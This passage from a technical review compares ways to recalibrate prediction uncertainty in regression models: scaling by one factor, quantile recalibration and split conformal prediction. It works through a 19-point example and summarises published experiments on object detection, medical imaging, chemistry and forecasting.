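After recalibration, the 50% intervals are too wide, and the 99% intervals miss 2.6 times as often as they should. Checking only the 90% intervals would reveal neither problem. No other factor would fix both. Widening all intervals by a further 26% would correct the 99% level, but the 50% intervals would then contain 70% of outcomes.

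Heavy tails are common in practice. Pernot fitted Student's t distributions to the standardised residuals of his 33 materials data sets and found very good fits for all but two. The fitted degrees of freedom ranged from 1 to 1,743. The distribution is practically Gaussian at the upper end, but a number of sets had heavy tails, with values below 6. With 2 or fewer degrees of freedom, the variance is infinite, and the mean of z² does not converge as the calibration set grows. All these sets had already been recalibrated with a polynomial adjustment of σ, so even a more flexible correction of σ does not remove the tails.

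The 95% intervals often still have close to 95% coverage when the errors aren't Gaussian. The Gaussian multiplier is 1.96, and the multiplier for a Student's t distribution with variance 1 and at least 3 degrees of freedom is between about 1.85 and 2.00. For a Laplace distribution, it is 2.12.

*Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026) keeps the corrected variance but changes the multiplier for Gaussian processes, which predict a value from its correlation with nearby observations. If the assumed smoothness of the correlation is badly wrong, the standardised errors can have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the intervals then cover too little even when the variance is right on average. The method therefore uses a Student's t multiplier, chosen to approximate the excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of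 held-out residuals. This multiplier corrects for the shape of the errors, not for the uncertainty in s as the 1.729 above does.

Another option is to replace the Gaussian likelihood with a Laplace one. Laves and colleagues show that if the model predicts a Laplace distribution with scale σ, the factor is the mean of |z| instead of its root mean square. On the 19 points this gives 1.55, so the half-widths are 1.08σ for the 50% interval, 3.57σ for the 90% interval and 7.15σ for the 99% interval. Compared with the scaled Gaussian intervals, these are narrower at low coverage levels and wider at high ones. The factor is also less sensitive to the largest residual, since removing that residual lowers it by 12%, compared with 16% for the Gaussian factor. However, Laves and colleagues did not test the Laplace version extensively, and it only replaces one assumed shape with another.

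A user can also check whether the shape is a problem by fitting the factor in two ways. In *TSCoNet*, a network that forecasts monthly rainfall and temperature for fifty cities, Kim and Kim (2026) compare a scale fitted by likelihood with one that matches the stated coverage. The two scales agree for Gaussian residuals but differ when the tails are heavy. On the 19 points, the likelihood gives 1.97, and the smallest factor whose 90% intervals hold at least 90% of the points is 3.4/1.645 = 2.07. With so few points, this difference is too small to show whether the shape is a problem.

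### The first experiments: road scenes and medical images

Levi and colleagues tested scaling on an object detector, which draws a box around each object in an image using four numbers, two for position and two for size. They trained the detector on COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 everyday photographs. Then they froze it and trained an added branch on the COCO training images to predict a σ for each number. They fitted s on one part of KITTI, a set of road scenes with 80,000 annotated objects, and measured the result on another part.

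All four outputs were overconfident, and the fitted factors lay between 1.1 and 1.2. The ENCE, which measures the typical relative error of σ, fell by at least half in each case except one, where it came very close:

| Box output | ENCE before | ENCE after scaling | ENCE after quantile recalibration | Coefficient of variation of σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.40 |
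| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.26 |

Quantile recalibration did better than scaling by one factor for the position and worse for the size. Levi and colleagues conclude that scaling performs about as well as a much more complex method. They also prefer it because it is less likely to overfit the calibration set and does not impose a minimum and maximum σ. However, the experiment is a mild test, because factors this close to 1 leave little to correct. The calibration images also came from a different data set than the training images, so it is unclear how much of the overconfidence came from overfitting and how much from the change of scene.

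Laves and colleagues trained three standard image networks (ResNet-101, DenseNet-201 and EfficientNet-B4) on each of four medical tasks: predicting the share of tumour cells in breast tissue, bone age, the position of a surgical instrument in video, and the position and orientation of a needle in 3D scans. To account for some of the uncertainty about the network's parameters, they ran each network 25 times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and added the variance of the 25 predicted means to the average predicted variance.

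They compared scaling with a more flexible recalibrator, a small neural network with 16 hidden units that maps the predicted uncertainty to a corrected one. The table lists results for ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet, in that order, averaged over five runs. The UCE is the weighted gap between squared error and variance, in percent.

| Task | Calibration images | Fitted s | UCE before | UCE after scaling | UCE after small network |
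|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | 600 | 2.37, 1.33, 1.77 | 0.49, 0.11, 0.46 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.17 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.47 |
| Bone age | 2,000 | 1.40, 2.54, 3.98 | 0.28, 0.31, 0.30 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 |
| Instrument | 2,248 | 3.50, 2.57, 1.79 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |
| Needle | 850 | 2.14, 1.26, 1.94 | 0.17, 0.04, 0.12 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.01 |

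All twelve factors are above 1, so every network was overconfident. Without the dropout variance, the factors were larger, up to 6.07. Scaling lowered the UCE in nine of the twelve cases, left it unchanged in two and raised it in one. The unchanged cases reflect a limitation of the UCE more than of scaling. For ResNet on the instrument task, the UCE stayed at 0.04 while the NLL on test data improved from −3.85 to −6.72.

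On breast tissue, the smallest data set, the small network had a higher UCE than scaling in all three cases, and for DenseNet it more than tripled the original value. Laves and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the 600 calibration images. But its NLL on this task, where lower is better, was −5.17, −6.03 and −6.16, against −5.16, −5.78 and −5.62 for scaling. They also note that its prediction intervals seemed more accurate there. The UCE is therefore the only evidence of overfitting. On bone age, with more than three times as many calibration images, the small network did at least as well as scaling on the UCE for all three networks.

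The 90% interval that held only about 50% of test outcomes was DenseNet's on bone age, where the fitted factor was 2.54. If the standardised residuals were Gaussian with that standard deviation, the interval would hold 48%, so the Gaussian assumption seems reasonable for this network. Scaling improved its intervals considerably. On some other tasks, especially the smaller ones, the low-level intervals were too wide after scaling, while the 99% intervals held about 99% of outcomes in every case. Laves and colleagues suggest too few calibration images or a non-Gaussian distribution as the cause. A non-Gaussian distribution fits better, because an error in s from too few images would make all the intervals too wide or all too narrow, whereas a sharp peak with heavy tails mainly makes the low-level ones too wide.

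### Current practice

Scaling by one factor is now a routine last step in models that predict physical quantities, often with a separate factor for each output. Lauer (2026), in *From Pixels to Newtons*, predicts hip and knee joint forces from ordinary video, using recordings from 26 patients whose implants measure the true force. The network outputs a mean and a σ for each of three force directions in every video frame. Lauer trained it with the β-NLL, the modified loss that left other networks overconfident. This network was overconfident too, with fitted factors of 1.87, 1.67 and 1.97 for the three directions.

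To keep calibration and test data separate, Lauer computed each patient's factors from only the other 25 patients' residuals. This separation is incomplete because the networks that produced those residuals had used the patient in question for training or validation. Intervals of two scaled standard deviations, which should contain 95.45% of outcomes, contained 92.5%, 94.7% and 95.4% in the three directions. Lauer calls the factors highly stable because their standard deviation across the 26 patients was at most 0.04. But any two factors share the residuals of 24 patients, so they are bound to be similar. The jackknife, a standard formula that corrects for this overlap, gives a standard error of about 0.2 when the standard deviation is 0.04.

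Coverage varied with the size of the force, which the average doesn't show. When Lauer sorted the trials by peak force along the main axis, coverage was 97.7% in the lowest third, 98.4% in the middle third and 87.5% in the highest third, which matters most to clinicians. Part of this gap may come from the sorting. If Lauer used the measured force, the top third contains many trials in which the force happened to be higher than expected, and even a perfectly calibrated model's intervals would miss more often there.

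Many models in chemistry get σ from the spread of an ensemble's predictions for the same input. Kellner and Ceriotti (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification by direct propagation of shallow ensembles*, apply the factor s to the ensemble members, multiplying each prediction's deviation from the ensemble mean by s. Any quantity a chemist later computes from the members, such as an average over a simulation, then has a corrected spread too.

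They tested scaling on ten general regression data sets using a relative log-likelihood, which is 0% for a constant σ equal to the RMSE and 100% for a σ equal to the actual size of each error. Ensembles of five networks trained only on squared error scored −2,825% on the largest data set, Years, and −4,120% on Protein. Scaling raised these scores to −16.8% and −51.6%, which is a large improvement but still worse than a constant σ. If the spread of the members is a poor guide to the errors, no single factor can make it a good one. For ensembles trained on the NLL, scaling made no statistically significant difference.

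*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* uses the same formula and score for models of atomic energies and forces. The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the energy, so scaling the members' energies also scales their forces, and in principle one factor could correct both. In models trained on the NLL for energies but on squared error for forces, it often did not. For the crystal barium titanate, the factor fitted on energies gave a force score of −640%, and a separate factor for forces raised it to 45%. For an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at moderate temperatures, a separate factor only raised the score from −598% to −42%. The σ for boron and fluorine atoms was much too small, while the σ for the atoms of the organic ion was about right, so no single factor could be right for both groups. Training the ensemble on the NLL for forces as well removed the difference between elements,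 raised the force score to 60%, and gave a fitted factor of 1.0 for forces.

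## Correcting the whole predictive distribution with quantile recalibration

A single scaling factor that widens the 99% intervals also widens the 50% ones. Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018, corrects each probability level separately. If only 74% of past outcomes fell below the model's 90% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 74% quantile.

### The algorithm

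The method needs a trained model and a calibration set of m points.

1. For each calibration point, compute the PIT, F(yᵢ | xᵢ), which for a Gaussian forecast is Φ(zᵢ).
2. For each p from 0 to 1, let R(p) be the share of these PIT values that are at most p.
3. Replace every new forecast F(y | x) by R(F(y | x)).

Kuleshov and colleagues estimate R with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to a set of points in squared error. Each point pairs a PIT value with the share of PIT values at or below it. These shares already rise with p, so the curve passes through every point, as Utpala and Rai (2020) point out in *Quantile Regularization*. Counting therefore gives the same estimate of R at the calibration points. Between them, counting gives a step function, while isotonic regression software usually interpolates linearly.

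For the 19 signed residuals, counting gives this map:

| Predicted level | Predicted quantile | Points below, of 19 | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | μ − 1.645σ | 3 | 16% |
| 10% | μ − 1.282σ | 5 | 26% |
| 50% | μ | 9 | 47% |
| 90% | μ + 1.282σ | 14 | 74% |
| 95% | μ + 1.645σ | 15 | 79% |
| 99% | μ + 2.326σ | 17 | 89% |

To build new intervals, we invert the map. The upper end of an 80% interval is the recalibrated 90% quantile. Of the 19 residuals, 17 (89%) are at most 2.2 and 18 (95%) are at most 2.9. The fraction first reaches 90% at 2.9, so the upper end is μ(x) + 2.9σ(x).

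### How it differs from scaling

It is easy to confuse this method with standard-deviation scaling. Both correct a trained model with a calibration set, and both descend from Platt scaling, a method for correcting classifiers. But scaling fits one number and always returns a Gaussian centred on μ(x), whereas quantile recalibration can change the shape of the distribution as well as its width. On the 19 points, the two methods give these intervals around μ(x), in units of σ(x):

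| Stated level | Scaling by one factor | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.33 to +1.33 | −1.3 to +1.4 |
| 80% | −2.53 to +2.53 | −2.5 to +2.9 |
| 90% | −3.24 to +3.24 | −3.4 to +5.0 |
| 99% | −5.08 to +5.08 | −3.4 to +5.0 |

They nearly agree at 50% and 80%. At 90%, the recalibrated interval is lopsided because the residuals range from −3.4 to 5.0.

The change of shape is easiest to see in the density. By the chain rule, the density of the recalibrated forecast is

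f*(y | x) = f(y | x) · g(F(y | x))

where g is the density of the PIT values. In other words, as *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) puts it, the new forecast is the old one weighted by the PIT density. An overconfident model has too many PIT values near 0 and 1, so the weighting moves probability from the middle of the forecast to its tails. If the PIT values are uniform, g equals 1 everywhere and nothing changes.

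For Gaussian forecasts, R(Φ(z)) is the share of standardised calibration residuals that are at most z. Quantile recalibration therefore replaces the standard Gaussian with the observed distribution of these residuals, then scales it by σ(x) and centres it on μ(x) as before. If the residuals are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, the result is the same as multiplying σ(x) by s, given enough data.

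Quantile recalibration can fix problems that scaling can't. Suppose outcomes lie one σ above the predicted mean on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Scaling gives a 90% interval from −2.33σ to +2.33σ around the predicted mean, and nearly all the misses fall above it. With a large calibration set, quantile recalibration gives −0.645σ to +2.645σ, which is 29% narrower and has equal numbers of misses on both sides.

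Like scaling, quantile recalibration preserves the ratio between the interval widths at any two inputs. If σ is twice as large for one scan as for another, the first scan's recalibrated interval is also twice as wide, whether or not its errors are twice as large.

### The guarantee

Suppose that R is the true distribution function of the PIT, and that it is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for every p,

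P( R(F(Y | X)) ≤ p ) = P( F(Y | X) ≤ R⁻¹(p) ) = R(R⁻¹(p)) = p

so the recalibrated forecast is probabilistically calibrated. The argument doesn't require Gaussian errors, a correct mean or a sensible σ.

In practice R is an estimate, so the guarantee of Kuleshov and colleagues holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. It also assumes that the calibration points are independent draws from the same distribution as the new inputs. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives an idea of how large the set must be. For m independent PIT values, the counted shares are within

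√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

of the true ones at all levels simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, use it for a similar map that corrects only the upper tail. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 31 percentage points for 19 calibration points and 4.3 for 1,000.

### The 2018 experiments

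Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight data sets from the public UCI repository, each with 194 to 8,192 examples. They recalibrated a Bayesian linear regression and a neural network that estimates its uncertainty by dropout, then measured the squared gap between stated and observed levels on the 25% of examples set aside for testing. This error fell in 14 of the 16 cases, for example from 0.183 to 0.024 for the neural network on stock prices. It rose slightly in the other two, both linear regressions, from 0.053 to 0.057 and from 0.073 to 0.083.

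The recalibrated neural network also had a lower calibration error on all eight data sets than two other uncertainty estimation methods, deep ensembles and concrete dropout, which learns the dropout rate. The comparison favours the recalibrated network because Kuleshov and colleagues did not recalibrate the other two methods.

On a larger task, a network estimated the depth of every pixel in outdoor photographs. Recalibration lowered its calibration error from 0.055 to 0.024 without reducing its accuracy. In another experiment, a recurrent network forecast the daily sales of one grocery item in four stores. Its original 90% intervals missed most of the sales figures, while the recalibrated ones contained about 90% of them.

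An inventory simulation then used the sales forecasts to model demand, with an agent deciding how much of a perishable item to order. The item had a shelf life of five days, sold for $1.99 and cost $1.29. The agent earned an average of $61,690 per store with the recalibrated forecasts, 1.3% more than with a deep ensemble ($60,894) and 2.7% more than with concrete dropout ($60,082). Kuleshov and colleagues conclude that calibration helps planning, but they don't report the profit for the same network without recalibration, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recalibration.

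### Fitting the map on the training data

Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting R on a separate calibration set or, if data are scarce, training several models on different parts of the data and fitting R to the predictions each makes on the part it has not seen. In their experiments, however, they fitted R on the training set and reported no significant overfitting.

The improvements are still real, because Kuleshov and colleagues measured them on test data. But the guarantee doesn't cover a map R fitted on the training data, because an overfitted network looks calibrated there and R would correct nothing. The 2018 experiments therefore show that the method works for models that overfit little. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute miscalibration to models that are too simple to represent the true distribution, and that kind of error also appears in the training data.

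Utpala and Rai got much less favourable results. Isotonic recalibration increased the calibration error on five of ten data sets for dropout networks and on seven of ten for deep ensembles. They attribute the increases to the isotonic curve overfitting small data sets. It worked very well on the largest sets, lowering the ensemble's error from 6.57% to 0.07% on Year, which has more than 500,000 examples.

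That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On Kin8nm, a data set of 8,192 simulated robot-arm movements, the ensemble's error rose from 1.2% to 19.1%. Even a few hundred independent points would determine R well enough to avoid such a large increase. Fitting R on the training data, as Utpala and Rai describe, would explain it. The ensemble was nearly calibrated on test data, so its intervals would have looked too wide on the training data, where errors are smaller. R would then have narrowed intervals that were about right for test data.

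Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, compared fitting the map on the training data with fitting it on up to 2,000 points held out from that data. They used the same two kinds of model as the 2018 experiments on ten data sets. The two ways of fitting gave similar results overall. On the training data, quantile recalibration lowered the average calibration error for every data set and both models.

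But for the dropout network on Ames, a data set of house prices, Wessel and Allen found that a map fitted on the training data raised the calibration error within five price ranges from 8.7 to 9.8 (in hundredths). With a held-out set, the error fell from 5.1 to 2.7. Holding out data seems the safer default, since one rarely knows in advance how much a network has overfitted.

### The random-uncertainty objection

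Levi and colleagues criticize quantile recalibration because it can make practically any forecast probabilistically calibrated, even if the forecast's predicted uncertainty is unrelated to its errors.

In their Cauchy example from section 1, the outcome is standard Gaussian and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution centered at zero with a randomly drawn width γ. The PIT is exactly uniform, so there is nothing for recalibration to correct.

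The individual intervals are useless, however. The 90% interval extends 6.31γ on either side of zero. If γ is 0.1, the interval is ±0.63 and contains 47% of outcomes. If γ is 2, it is ±12.6 and contains nearly all of them. Coverage is 90% only on average over draws of γ. Levi and colleagues note that a similar example exists with Gaussian forecasts but has no simple formula.

In the synthetic experiment from section 2, the σ values were random and far too large. They ranged from 1 to 10, while the outcome was Gaussian with a mean and standard deviation both equal to the input x, which lay between 0.1 and 1. A quantile map fitted on 6,000 held-out points still made the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. But after recalibration, an input that drew σ = 10 had an interval ten times as wide as one that drew σ = 1, regardless of the actual noise at either input. Levi and colleagues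 call this extremely undesirable in safety-critical applications, where someone might rely on such a σ.

Levi and colleagues attribute the problem to the definition of calibration rather than to the algorithm. In their object-detection experiment, where σ was informative, quantile recalibration reduced the ENCE about as much as scaling did. Scaling would not have fixed the random σ either, since it also preserves the ratios between widths. They contribute a test that detects the problem but do not offer a correction for it.

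Kuleshov and colleagues also did not claim that calibration was sufficient. They pointed out that a forecaster who ignores the input can be calibrated, so they asked for sharpness too, which they measured by the average predicted variance. This score would have revealed the problem in the synthetic experiment. If the network learns the mean exactly, the recalibrated variance at an input is σ² times the variance of z, and the variance of z is the mean squared error times the average of 1/σ². For σ uniform between 1 and 10, the average of σ² is 37 and the average of 1/σ² is 0.1, so the average recalibrated variance is 3.7 times the mean squared error. Giving every input the same variance would achieve calibration with an average variance equal to the mean squared error.

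But average variance is a weak measure of how informative σ is. In the same experiment, the ideal forecaster, who knows the noise at each input, has the same average variance as the one who gives every input the same σ, whereas a proper score would distinguish them.

### Errors that cancel in the pooled map

Errors can also cancel in models less contrived than one with random σ values. Shahroudi and Kull simulated two equally common groups of predictions whose errors in the upper tail were opposite. The pooled PIT values were uniform, so quantile recalibration could not correct these errors, and the average calibration error above a chosen threshold was 6.5 percentage points. Correcting the probability of exceeding the threshold and the distribution above it separately reduced this to 3.6 points. On eight real data sets, quantile recalibration lowered the error over all levels from 4.8 to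 3.5 points, but lowered the error above the threshold only from 17.4 to 16.5.

Wessel and Allen found the same problem with German electricity prices, which are occasionally negative when generation exceeds demand. A neural network's forecasts for 2019 and 2020 were well calibrated on average but exaggerated how negative the negative prices would be. Quantile recalibration left the calibration error for these prices almost unchanged (0.061 before and 0.064 after). Wessel and Allen instead divided prices into five ranges, one for negative prices, fitted a separate quantile map in each, and rescaled the probabilities of the ranges to match their observed frequencies. This reduced the error for negative prices to 0.005. The CRPS worsened slightly, from 2.65 euros per megawatt-hour for the original forecasts to 2.67 with one map and 2.70 with five.

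In *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, Kuleshov and Deshpande (2021) call Kuleshov's own 2018 definition a "limited notion". In their time-series example, quantile recalibration relabels the 99% interval as the 90% interval. Nine of ten points then lie inside, but the intervals are wider everywhere, including where they were already wide enough. Their newer method targets distribution calibration instead, so it can correct narrow and wide forecasts differently.

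### Steps, kinks and a smooth version

Quantile recalibration also has practical drawbacks, which are greatest when the calibration set is small. If one estimates R by counting, the recalibrated distribution function is a step function. With the 19 points, each forecast puts all its probability on 19 exact values, 1/19 on each. Such a forecast has no density, so the NLL is infinite for almost any new outcome. Shahroudi and Kull warn that the ordinary log score is unsuitable for these forecasts, though the CRPS still works.

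Joining the points with straight lines gives a continuous distribution function with a kink at every calibration point. The density jumps at each kink, as Utpala and Rai point out, and the jumps can be enormous in the tails. Dheur and Ben Taieb use a version that assigns level k/(m + 1) to the k-th smallest PIT value. With the 19 points, this places 5% of the probability between z = 2.9 and z = 5.0 and another 5% above 5.0. The original Gaussian assigns almost no probability to either region, so the map multiplies its density by 27 in the lower region and by about 174,000 in the upper one. As a result, the density at z = 5.1 is about 2,400 times the density at z = 4.9, which makes no sense as a forecast.

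Dheur and Ben Taieb therefore propose a smooth map based on kernel density estimation. Counting adds 1/m to R(p) as soon as p passes a PIT value. The smooth version replaces this jump with a gradual rise:

R(p) = (1/m) Σ S(τ(p − Zᵢ)), with S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here Zᵢ are the PIT values, and τ controls how steep each rise is. They use τ = 100, so most of each rise happens within about 0.04 in p. In their tests, the linear map raised the NLL significantly, while the smooth one improved calibration without a large increase in NLL.

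Smoothing has a weakness at the ends of the scale. The residuals 2.9 and 5.0 have PIT values of 0.998 and 0.9999997, which differ by far less than 0.04, so the smooth map hardly distinguishes them. For the 19 points, the formula also runs only from 0.05 to 0.94, so an implementation has to rescale it to reach 0 and 1 and obtain a valid distribution.

No recalibration curve can supply information about the tails that the calibration set lacks. In the table above, the 90% and 99% intervals are identical because every central interval with a stated level above 89.5% runs from the smallest residual to the largest. If the points are exchangeable, a twentieth residual is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it falls within this range with probability 18/20, or 90%. The interval labelled 99% therefore misses ten times as often as it should. Dividing the counts by m + 1 instead of m corrects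 the labels, and Dheur and Ben Taieb show that quantile recalibration then becomes a conformal method. With this correction and 19 points, the upper end of the 99% interval is infinite.

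## Rescaling intervals by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the ranks of past errors. Its coverage guarantee holds for any calibration set size and any error distribution. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the idea in the early 2000s. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set, as the previous two methods do.

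### Choosing the multiplier by rank

For a Gaussian model, a calibration set of m points and a stated level of 1 − α, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute |zᵢ| = |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)| / σ(xᵢ) for each calibration point.
2. Sort these m values from smallest to largest.
3. Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest value. If k is larger than m, set q to infinity.
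4. For a new input x, output the interval μ(x) ± qσ(x).

With the 19 points and a stated level of 90%, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest value is 3.4. For the child with a predicted bone age of 120 months and a σ of 8, the interval grows from 106.8–133.2 months to 92.8–147.2. The other levels work the same way:

| Stated level | Rank k | Conformal multiplier q | Multiplier from scaling by one factor |
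|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1.3 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 16 | 2.5 | 2.53 |
| 90% | 18 | 3.4 | 3.24 |
| 95% | 19 | 5.0 | 3.86 |
| 99% | 20 | infinite | 5.08 |

The two methods almost agree up to 90%. At 95%, the conformal interval is 30% wider than the scaled one because q is the largest of the 19 values. At 99%, k is 20 and there is no 20th value, so the conformal interval is the whole number line. Scaling gives a finite 99% interval only because it assumes a Gaussian shape. A finite conformal interval at 99% requires at least 99 calibration points.

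Since q depends on the order of the errors, a single extreme error often has no effect on it. Removing the residual of 5.0 leaves 18 points, so k is ⌈0.9 × 19⌉ = 18 and the 90% multiplier is still 3.4, while the multiplier from scaling falls from 3.24 to 2.71. If a labelling mistake turned the 5.0 into 50, the conformal multiplier would stay at 3.4, while scaling would give 19. The outlier does affect the conformal multiplier when the level is high enough that q equals the outlier, and here the 95% multiplier would rise to 50.

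### The rank argument

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Suppose that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable. The model depends only on the training data, so |z| is the same function for all m + 1 points, and the m + 1 values of |z| are exchangeable too. If no two of them are equal, the new point's value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1.

The new outcome lies inside its interval exactly when its |z| is at most q, the k-th smallest of the other m values. This happens exactly when its rank among all m + 1 values is k or less, so

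P( Y lies in μ(X) ± qσ(X) ) = k / (m + 1)

Rounding up adds less than 1 to (1 − α)(m + 1), which gives

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1)

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, credit the lower bound to Vovk and add the upper bound. The lower bound also holds when some values are equal, but the upper bound can fail. In the earlier example where every error is +1 or −1 and σ is always 1, every |z| is 1, so q is 1 and the 50% intervals contain every outcome.

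With 19 calibration points, coverage exactly equals the stated level at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, because 20 times each level is a whole number. A stated level of 92% gives k = 19, the same interval as 95%. The rank formula uses m + 1 because the new point is ranked along with the m calibration points. Taking the 99% quantile of the 19 values directly would give rank ⌈0.99 × 19⌉ = 19 and a multiplier of 5.0, and the resulting interval would cover only 95%.

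The coverage probability is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, so the coverage for a particular calibration set can be lower.

### What a wrong model costs

The proof uses only the order of the residuals, so μ and σ can be wrong and the errors need not be Gaussian. For Laplace errors, q approaches the correct multiplier at every level as the calibration set grows, whereas no single scaling factor is correct at every level.

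Conformal prediction gives a bad model wide intervals rather than low coverage. Lei and colleagues simulated 500 examples with 490 input variables each and predicted the outcomes by ridge regression, a linear method. They built the intervals from the plain errors |y − μ|, without using σ. Where the true relationship was linear, the 90% intervals contained 90.7% of outcomes and were 3.4 wide on average. In a harder setting, where every method they tried predicted poorly, the intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes and were 15.0 wide.

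Multiplying every σ by a constant before conformal rescaling doesn't change the intervals. Halving every σ, for example, doubles every |z| and therefore q, so qσ stays the same. Applying standard-deviation scaling first is therefore pointless. Like the two earlier methods, conformal rescaling keeps the ratios between the σ values at different inputs, so it can't make the random σ values of Levi and colleagues informative.

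The interval is also symmetric around μ(x), so it doesn't correct a bias in the mean. In the earlier example, where outcomes lie one σ too high on average, q approaches 2.28 and nearly all the misses lie above the interval. Ranking the signed residuals instead sets the two ends separately. For a 90% interval on the 19 points, the upper end is the residual at rank 0.95 × 20 = 19, or 5.0, and the lower end is the smallest residual, −3.4.

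The interval from −3.4σ to 5.0σ misses on each side with probability 1/20. It is 8.4σ wide, compared with 6.8σ for the symmetric interval. Both have 90% coverage, so the extra width only makes misses equally likely on the two sides. Calibrating the two ends separately also requires more data, at least 39 points for a finite 95% interval instead of 19.

### Three scores

The proof works for any fixed rule that assigns each point a number, the score, which is larger the worse y fits the prediction at x. After finding the k-th smallest calibration score q, the user outputs every y whose score is at most q. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in conformal prediction, because a poor one can make the intervals uninformative or far too wide. Three scores are common in regression:

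- The absolute residual |y − μ(x)| gives μ(x) ± q, an interval of the same width for every input.
- The normalised residual |y − μ(x)| / σ(x) gives μ(x) ± qσ(x). This is conformal rescaling as described above.
- Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed in 2019, starts from a predicted lower quantile l(x) and upper quantile u(x). The score is the distance by which y falls outside them, and is negative if y lies inside. The interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q.

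For a Gaussian model, the predicted quantiles are μ(x) ± cσ(x), so the third interval is μ(x) ± (cσ(x) + q). The second score therefore multiplies the predicted half-width by a constant, while the third adds q to it. This q can be negative, which narrows the intervals of an underconfident model.

The difference is visible when σ varies. Suppose that, in the ordered list of the 19 absolute residuals, the points in odd places have a σ of 2 months and the others a σ of 8 months. The 90% intervals are then:

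| Score | q | Half-width at σ = 2 | Half-width at σ = 8 | Points inside, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 20.0 months | 20.0 months | 20.0 months | 18 |
| Normalised residual | 3.4 | 6.8 months | 27.2 months | 18 |
| Conformalised quantiles | 6.84 months | 10.1 months | 20.0 months | 18 |

All three have the same guarantee. If the model's σ is too small by the same factor for every input, multiplying is the right correction. If the model omits a source of error that is about equally large for every input, adding a constant is closer to the right correction.

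Multiplying is riskier when some σ values are close to zero, as in the overfitted networks of section 1. An input with a tiny σ gets a tiny interval, and enough such points in the calibration set raise q, which widens the intervals for the other inputs. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) offers one remedy, a score whose denominator is γ + λ, where λ is a measure of the expected error at that input and γ is a constant. The larger γ is, the closer the score comes to the plain absolute residual.

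Lei and colleagues compared the first two scores on 1,000 simulated points whose noise grew with the input. They used the training half of the data to estimate the mean absolute deviation of the error at each input, a measure that exists for some heavy-tailed distributions that have no standard deviation. On 5,000 new points, the constant-width 90% intervals contained 89.7% of outcomes and the normalised ones 89.9%. The normalised intervals were 11% narrower on average (1.105 against 1.247). Their coverage also stayed near 90% across the range of inputs, while the constant-width intervals covered more than 90% of outcomes where the noise was low and less where it was high. If the noise is constant, the normalised intervals are generally a little wider, because estimating the error size adds variability.

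Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, compared all three scores on a sine curve with noise whose standard deviation rises from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0.7 at x = 1. The constant-width intervals, built around a random forest's predictions, were too wide at low x and too narrow at high x. Even with a perfectly learned mean, a constant-width 90% interval would extend 0.73 on either side and contain practically every outcome at x = 0 but 70% at x = 1. The widths of the intervals from conformalised quantile regression followed the noise level much more closely.

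Araz and Spannowsky also fitted a Gaussian process. Its intervals suited the data at low x but were too narrow at high x. They rescaled the intervals with the normalised score and conclude that this made them wide enough where the process had underestimated the noise. But this rescaling multiplies every σ by the same q, so if the original intervals were about right at low x, widening them enough for high x must make them too wide at low x.

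### Where the normalised score comes from

Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction for regression in 2002, under the name inductive confidence machines. Rousseau and Messoudi (2026), in *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, trace normalised scores to the same work. Papadopoulos and various co-authors followed it with a 2008 paper on normalised scores for regression, the nearest-neighbour version, and a 2011 paper on neural networks, all cited in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (2023). Lei and colleagues brought normalised scores to a wider statistical audience as "locally-weighted" conformal inference. They showed that the finite-sample coverage bounds still hold, because dividing by an estimated error size is just another choice of score.

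Rousseau and Messoudi extend the idea to models that predict several numbers at once. They start from a box with one side length per output and score each point by the smallest factor by which the box must be scaled to contain its errors. They include the new point's unknown errors when they set the side lengths, because a box built from the calibration errors alone would treat the new point differently from the others, and the rank argument would fail. They then work out which errors would be consistent with the result. The joint coverage met the guarantee on 29 real data sets.

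### Quantile recalibration as a conformal method

Quantile recalibration guarantees calibration only in the limit of a large calibration set if the count of PIT values is divided by m. Dividing by m + 1 gives a guarantee for any size:

R(p) = (1/(m + 1)) Σ 1{Zᵢ ≤ p}

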